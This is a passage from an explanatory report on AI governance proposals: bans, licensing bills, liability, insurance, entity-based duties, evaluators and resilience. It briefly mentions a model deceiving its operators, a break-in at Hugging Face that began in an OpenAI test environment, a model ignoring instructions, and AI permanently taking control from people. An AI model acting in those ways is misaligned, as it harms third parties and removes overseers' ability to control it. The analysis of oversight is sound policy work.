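Some proposals would stop development rather than sale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, used an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused its training.

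In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, so a company could not end the ban with evidence of safety alone.

| Proposal | Evidence required | Who would supply it | If the evidence is missing |
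|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Trials of safety and effectiveness, and a plan to prevent misuse | Developer | No sale |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Proof that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable | Developer | No use |
| Arbel and colleagues | What the model can do and whether people can control it, from the research stage on | Mainly the developer | Regulators err towards caution |
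| 2023 letter | Shared safety rules, with checks by outside experts | Laboratories and independent experts | Governments impose a moratorium if laboratories won't pause |
| 2025 statement | Scientific agreement and public support | Scientists and the public | The ban continues |

Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill goes further than the 2025 statement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would stand regardless of new evidence unless Congress changed the law, so it would not meet the European Commission's condition that precautionary measures remain open to review.

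Supporters of prohibition believe superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. If that loss is a million times as large as the benefit, the release rule allows release only if the chance of the loss is below about one in a million. Nobody could demonstrate so low a probability for a system that doesn't exist yet. Opponents therefore have to argue that the loss would be much smaller or less likely, or that developers should not bear the burden of proof.

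A ban on development is also hard to write. Officials can't test whether an unbuilt system is superintelligent, so they would need a substitute such as a limit on training compute, and there is little agreement on where to set one. If only one country stopped, developers elsewhere could continue, perhaps with less care. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that did not commit them to slowing down. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

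### Licensing without a law

The Trump administration came close to proposing licences in 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested approving AI models as the FDA approves medicines, but the technology industry and others in the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The president's executive order in June instead asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

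The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing by order alone, because it would need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. But the order did require the government to develop a benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this benchmark as the part that a mandatory system would need most.

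Within weeks the government was restricting models anyway. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, in a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". The Center for American Progress says that the government's export controls ended public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and that the voluntary framework had become "de facto licensing". In July, CNBC reported that officials were also choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

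The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Under this arrangement, a company may have to wait for the government, as it would for a licence, but outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. A licensing law could at least require the government to publish its criteria, give reasons for each decision and allow appeals.

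### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, so the government would not have to do all the testing.

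In the previous Congress, a group of U.S. senators introduced a similar bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the same department.

Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but this is weaker than requiring developers to get approval before release. Suppose evaluators test a model and cannot tell whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Under these bills, the developer could release the model unless the government blocked it. If the law required approval, the developer would have to wait until the regulator decided that the evidence was good enough.

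In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made a similar case to the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations.

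Much would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. New York's hiring audits show how little an outside audit can achieve when the audited company hires the auditor and the law sets no passing grade. Approval before release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In its letter, the coalition addresses this by asking for evaluation before companies use models internally as well.

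The bill's prospects are uncertain. It has no Republican backer, and senators said in September that none of the AI bills then under discussion was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Objections to requiring proof of safety

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution gives no guidance, because inaction carries risks too. A regulator who blocks a model that could detect cancers leaves some patients worse off. A rule against doing anything not yet shown to be safe would therefore also forbid the regulator from blocking the model.

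Defenders can reply that the release rule already counts the lost benefit, and that they want strong precaution only where the possible loss is far greater than that benefit or is irreversible. This is a good answer for a model that might help start a pandemic, but a weak one for the hiring tool, whose mistakes and benefits are of similar size. Requiring proof of safety from the tool but not from the recruiters it replaces could also keep a worse system in place.

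Critics also worry about delay. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an advanced model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. The size of *B* therefore matters, but so does whether the model is delayed or permanently refused. Suppose a test reliably reveals whether a model is harmful, but waiting for the result reduces the benefit by 10 percent. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, testing first is better than immediate release whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.1 percent. At 0.5 percent, immediate release has an expected value of 0.5, and testing first about 0.9.

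This result depends on both the delay and the test. If waiting halved the benefit, testing would be worthwhile only above about 0.5 percent. If waiting reduced the benefit by 10 percent but the test missed half of all harmful models, the threshold would be about 0.2 percent. A test that missed all harmful models would cause delay without improving safety.

Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. If approval cost €5 million, it would take 0.5 percent of a €1 billion budget but 50 percent of a €10 million budget. The same essay warns that start-ups, universities and open-source developers could not survive the delays. A law could exempt all but the most advanced models, which few small organisations can afford to train. But if the law used a fixed compute threshold to define those models, the exemption would shrink over time.

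The hardest objection is that there is no agreed way to test whether a model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner in June 2026, defended a bill that would license private verifiers, giving as its reason that "the tests don't exist yet". Without good tests, a regulator could refuse every application, which would amount to a ban, or approve companies for completing paperwork. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, warns of such "check-box certification" and of companies gaining influence over the regulator.

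The best reply is that a licensing requirement can push developers to create the missing tests. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how medicines worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers would have a similar reason if they had to provide evidence of safety before selling their products. But a drug trial usually tests whether patients with one disease do better with the drug than without it. Developers of a general-purpose model would have to test it across thousands of uses and against attackers who adapt to its safeguards.

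### What drug licensing has cost

In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, many of them children. AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* recounts that Congress responded with the 1938 law that first required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, but in relatively few in the United States.

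Congress then also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after this change, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists blamed the law for only part of the fall, because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain.

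Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on the least favourable figures, the gain was two and a half times the loss. However, the FDA was still reviewing every drug, so this supports paying for enough reviewers rather than abolishing approval.

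The right amount of proof also varies between drugs. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, found that the usual statistical standard is too strict for treatments of the deadliest diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, and too lenient for some milder ones. The release rule implies the same, because a patient with no other treatment has more to gain from an uncertain drug. A licensing agency that followed this advice would adjust the proof it requires to the stakes, much as a risk-based regulator does.

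The FDA already does this to some extent through accelerated approval, which accepts weaker evidence at first, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival, and relies more on checks after sale. In *Automating FDA Regulation*, Marks reports criticism that this has lowered the agency's standards. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a few thousand users, watch for problems and then decide on wider release. This would work best for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could switch it off. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the regulator would need much stronger evidence before the first release.

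## Liability, duties on companies, and resilience, from 2023

Lawmakers can also try to reduce the dangers of AI without deciding in advance which uses are dangerous. Liability rules make companies pay for the harm they cause. Entity-based regulation supervises the companies that develop the most powerful AI, and resilience measures help everyone else limit the damage and recover from it. All three ideas are older than AI, but they have become much more prominent in the AI debate since 2023.

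### How liability makes companies careful

In most claims for accidental injury, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that someone was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

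Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. The tests would reduce the expected harm from $2 million to $500,000, which is more than enough to justify their cost. Under negligence, a court should find the developer careless if it skipped them, so the developer would expect to pay $2 million in damages without the tests and only their $1 million cost with them. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $2 million without the tests and $1.5 million with them, including the cost of the tests. Either rule gives the developer a reason to run the tests.

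The remaining $500,000 of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. If releasing the model would earn $1.2 million before these costs, the developer would gain $200,000 under negligence and lose $300,000 under strict liability. If nobody else benefits from the model, strict liability gives the better result, because the release does more harm than good. But if users would gain $5 million that the developer can't charge them for, strict liability could prevent a release well worth the risk.

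Strict liability also rewards a developer for finding precautions that courts don't know about. This matters for AI because experts disagree about what a careful developer should do. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls the need to prove negligence one of two main weaknesses of current American law. The other is that courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation.

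Unlike risk tiers, liability doesn't depend on a list of dangerous uses. It also compensates injured people, which Kaminski finds risk regulation typically does not do. But it doesn't solve much of the difficulty that led scholars to favour early rules. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show that the AI system caused the harm, and small losses, such as €5, aren't worth a lawsuit.

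### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A $100 million safety measure that removed the risk would save society a net $900 million but leave the developer $90 million worse off.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It is less serious for the largest technology companies, which are worth trillions of dollars. But no company could pay compensation for human extinction, and no one would be alive to sue.

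In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this kind, where compensation is impossible. He therefore wants courts to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens, by adding punitive damages to the compensation for that accident. The developer would then pay while it still had money and the victims were still alive.

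In the example, the developer expects to pay $10 million of a $1 billion expected loss, so it can ignore the other $990 million. Suppose the same model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller, $50 million accident. If a court added $4.95 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the expected punitive payment would be 20 percent of that, or $990 million. The developer would then have a financial reason to buy the $100 million safety measure, if the measure also prevented the smaller accident.

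These punitive damages would be 99 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, so courts probably couldn't adopt the proposal without a change in the law. The proposal also fails if smaller accidents are too rare. If the chance of one were 5 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $19.8 billion, about twice what the developer is worth.

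The developer could also prevent the smaller accident without making a catastrophe less likely. It might spend $5 million on a filter that stopped its chatbot from making one kind of embarrassing mistake, and avoid $1 billion in expected payments. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to eliminate the warning signs and leave the danger. He answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the warning sign is linked to the danger. A developer should pay far more if its model deceived its operators to finish a task than if it gave a customer the wrong opening hours, even if both did the same damage.

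To set these damages, a court would need to estimate the probability of the $1 trillion disaster, and risk tiers lack that estimate too. If experts' estimates ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, the punitive damages for the same small accident would range from about $5 million to about $50 billion. The court would at least have evidence from an actual accident, which legislators would not have when listing risky uses.

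### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to carry insurance for harm they couldn't afford to pay for themselves. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more, and might refuse to cover the most careless.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. If the AI developer had the same cover on top of its own $10 billion, victims of the $1 trillion disaster could recover $26 billion, or 2.6 percent of their losses. Insurance would therefore help most with large accidents that fall well short of catastrophe.

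Insurance would also bring back risk assessment, since insurers need to estimate the probability of an accident before they can set a price. The law itself might use something like tiers. According to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026), his framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to measure those capabilities before the developer could know how much cover to buy.

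Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider it a useful way to fill gaps until regulators act. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. He has the better argument for accidents that a developer or its insurer can pay for. For a catastrophe, his proposal depends on estimates that nobody can yet make well and on courts changing the rules on punitive damages.

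### Liability law in the EU

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the liability rules that it had left out of the AI Act. Unlike strict liability, its AI Liability Directive would still have required injured people to show that someone was at fault, but it would have let judges order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. Judges could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty led to the harmful result, if the breach had probably influenced what the system did.

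This would have helped the applicants whom the retail chain wrongly rejected, because they can't see how the hiring tool scored them. It would also have brought risk tiers into liability law, since the right to evidence covered only high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

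The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and confirms that software, including AI, is a product. If an AI system in a lift closed the doors on a passenger, the passenger would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume it if it is likely.

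The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A lost job interview is none of these, so the rejected applicants would normally get nothing under it. They can claim compensation for a breach of data protection law or sue for discrimination under national law, but without the help that the withdrawn directive offered.

The product liability rules apply whatever a system's risk tier, so someone injured by low-risk software can claim too. But the tiers still affect how easily an injured person can win. A judge must presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the AI Act has far more such rules for high-risk systems.

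### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce such AI.

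They object to thresholds based on training compute mainly because newer models get much of their ability in other ways. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was a small model that reasoned before answering and did better at mathematics and programming than many larger ones. It was almost certainly below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include failed runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

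If a law instead applied once a model showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, even though the public depends on them to do so.

Rules based on uses have a different problem, which is that they can cover routine business activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs and services. When a small business advertises a vacancy on social media, the platform's algorithm determines who sees it, so the business might have had to write an assessment before posting. The AI Act's high-risk list also includes systems that place targeted job advertisements.

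They compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Similarly, an AI company could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, employ someone who sabotages its safety systems, or use a dangerous model internally without selling it. Rules for the sale or use of individual models would miss many of these risks. Duties on the company could cover events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test environment.

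Company-level duties can also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. If a law required a report for every new model, a developer that changed its chatbot a little each week would have to work out which change triggered the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest the developer could instead make regular reports on any major new abilities it had found, and disclose any especially risky decisions between those reports.

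A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting itself up. If it spent $1.8 billion through two subsidiaries, each would spend only $900 million. American banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one in some cases, and a regulator could easily watch so few developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies. They expect large developers to need special rules even then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This is already a problem to some extent. A company that spends $20 million on a biology model would be far below the threshold, even if its model could help design a virus. The software company in the hiring example would also be far below it. The proposal deliberately leaves such specialised tools to other laws.

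A spending threshold still involves a judgement about risk, because it assumes that the biggest spenders pose the greatest danger. Choosing the duties involves more such judgements. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties without choosing between them. These range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear power plants, and include appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board. British banks were also under entity-based regulation in 2007, but the regulator missed the danger at Northern Rock.

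### State laws and federal bills

California and New York have passed laws for large AI developers. A company owes the full set of duties only if it has trained a large enough model and has high enough revenue, so the laws aren't purely entity-based. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would go further.

| | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
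| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | State officials receive reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same companies | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
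| FRONTIER Act | Developers above thresholds for compute, revenue and spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Introduced in July 2026, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft of December 2026 |

The two state laws differ most in how quickly they require reports. New York's law requires a developer to report a serious incident caused by its model within 72 hours of learning about it. California's allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

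New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law closer to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier AI bill has since passed in Illinois.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each large developer must write a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has abilities that could pose such a risk. The law has no official risk tiers, but developers have to write something similar of their own. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

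This is one reason to prefer safety standards written by the government, as does the coalition whose letter ARI published. California's approach at least makes companies' promises public and penalizes companies that break them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded company that sells nothing. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay on the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that had investors but no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover such a company once it spent more than $1 billion a year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the bill also has a spending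 threshold and would let a new Commerce Department official raise all the thresholds later.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that legal definitions of frontier models may diverge. It wants a federal agency to define these models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition over time. This would track risk more closely than a fixed numerical threshold, but officials would again have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

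Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. That version contains no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act's three sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The draft would also let a federal agency limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. This limit would apply to all of the developer's work, so it could cover research that never leads to a product.

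The same draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could probably have used such a rule to claim its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI was careless. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a separate draft by a House Democrat that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

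Hashim and colleagues see timing as the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers would not face most of the new duties until September 2028.

Another proposal would leave more of the regulating to the industry through a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its own members under government supervision. One already does this for American stockbrokers, and Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could change its rules faster than Congress can change the law, but the companies might come to control it.

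### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who check an AI company depend on what it chooses to show them. In the letter that ARI published, the coalition calls the leading laboratories' recent voluntary transparency commitments a step forward, but points out that they reach only as far as the companies allow. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally.

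Inside access could reveal problems that outsiders would miss. For example, a government evaluator at OpenAI might have told a regulator about the unusual communications that staff noticed in May 2026, two months before the company confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face.

Such evaluators would be better placed than New York's hiring auditors, who often depended on whatever data a client provided. But a company that invites evaluators can choose them, limit what they examine or end the arrangement, which would be much harder if the law required their presence.

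According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, these audits could have the same weakness as New York's. Government evaluators would have less reason to please developers, but the government would have to recruit enough experts.

Under tiers, companies mostly judge their own risks. Evaluators reduce this weakness, but someone still has to assess the risks. An evaluator who finds that a model succeeds at one in 20 attempted cyberattacks, for example, needs a standard for deciding whether that is too many.

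### Repairing the risk score

Regulators could also keep ranking by risk but treat the ranking as provisional. This is the aim of "really responsive" regulation, an approach that Black and Baldwin had already set out in 2008 and then applied to risk-based regulation after the financial crisis. They do not want to abandon risk scores. They want regulators to respond to five things that a score can easily miss:

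- how firms behave and what attitude they take to the rules
- which other institutions limit or support the regulator
- how different enforcement tools affect one another
- how well the system is working
- how all of these change

The third item matters for the Californian law. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own problems needs their cooperation, and heavy fines for every problem reported could make them keep quiet. Black and Baldwin conclude only that regulators should plan for this conflict, not that they should avoid penalties.

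They also divide a regulator's work into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing the results and changing course. New York City's hiring law failed at detection because the city waited for complaints and few arrived. The English hospital regulator did better at assessing results and changing course. Researchers could compare its scores with what inspectors later found, and the regulator replaced its scoring tool.

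A regulator can make its risk scores reflect how risk is changing. Canada's banking regulator requires its supervisors to record whether each bank's risk is rising or falling, and over what period. An AI regulator could do the same for developers, and so notice a company whose models were quickly getting better at hacking before it crossed any threshold. Black and Baldwin warn that without such adjustments, regulators will apply "yesterday's controls to today's problems".

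This approach deals with outdated and mechanical rankings, but it needs more staff and more judgement than a fixed list, which would strain a unit as small as the EU's. Companies would also find it harder to predict what a responsive regulator will ask of them. The process still centres on assessing risk, so Black and Baldwin's reform can't help with a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

### Preparing to recover

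In *Resilience: A New Tool in the Risk Governance Toolbox for Emerging Technologies* (2017), Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens argue that risk analysis and precaution both work badly when nobody can predict what a new technology will do, and that liability has limits too. They therefore propose that governments also invest in resilience, the capacity to deal with harm once it has begun.

For the hiring tool, resilience would mean keeping the rejected applications and enough experienced recruiters to reread them. If the chain discovered after a week that the tool had misread one file format, the recruiters could still interview the 50 good candidates it had rejected. If the chain discovered the error after a year, most of the jobs those candidates had applied for would have gone to other people.

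A single resilience measure can often protect against several dangers. A hospital that can run on paper records for three days is better prepared for an AI failure, a cyberattack or a storm, and nobody has to predict which will happen. This is the main advantage of resilience over risk tiers, which require someone to identify the dangerous systems beforehand.

Resilience has become a popular idea. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British internet searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 percent in a year. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

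Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. With Rishi Bommasani, they have since made it a main theme of a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against the dangers of AI and say it "must become central".

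They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think neither safer models nor restrictions on access will be enough. They also expect society to change more slowly than AI does, because hospitals, courts and companies take time to adopt new technology. They think institutions should use that time to reform themselves. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the wish to keep institutions as they are.

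The first part is stronger than the second. A government can't take back a dangerous model once developers publish it, so it has little choice but to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread. But slow adoption by hospitals and courts doesn't slow an attacker, who doesn't need permission to use a new model.

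Resilience also costs money, so whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how probable the harm is. In an earlier example, System B could cause 100,000 units of harm, with a probability somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. A measure that halved the damage would save 0.05 expected units at the low end and 500 at the high end. If it cost the equivalent of 10 units, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above one in 5,000. A government can partly avoid this problem by choosing measures that help against many dangers, but it still has to decide whether to protect hospitals or power stations first.

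Resilience does little for fairness either. It does not protect the first people harmed, who may be the same people risk tiers already overlook. The public would often pay for the protection, while developers would keep the profits from the models that made it necessary. Liability could correct some of this by making developers repay the costs.

### When there is no recovery

Some harm is permanent for its victims but still limited in size. Suppose an AI-designed virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every week. If doctors detect it after eight weeks, 25,600 people will have been infected, compared with 1,600 if they detect it after four. Better monitoring can't reverse deaths, but it could prevent most of them.

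Other harm can't be undone even when few people are affected at first. If thieves copy a set of fingerprints or the files of a powerful AI model, the owner can't take the copy back. Resilience in such cases means making the loss matter less. For example, banks can stop relying on fingerprints, and software companies can fix the weaknesses that the stolen model would find.

Neither answer works if AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from people. Preparations could make this less likely, for example if laboratories refused to produce dangerous genetic material or operators could disconnect a model that ignored instructions. But these measures have to work before the disaster is complete, so they are a form of prevention. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences, including safer models, rather than resilience alone. Anyone who thinks permanent catastrophe is likely will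 also want stronger controls on development, and deciding which developers and models need them requires judging risk.
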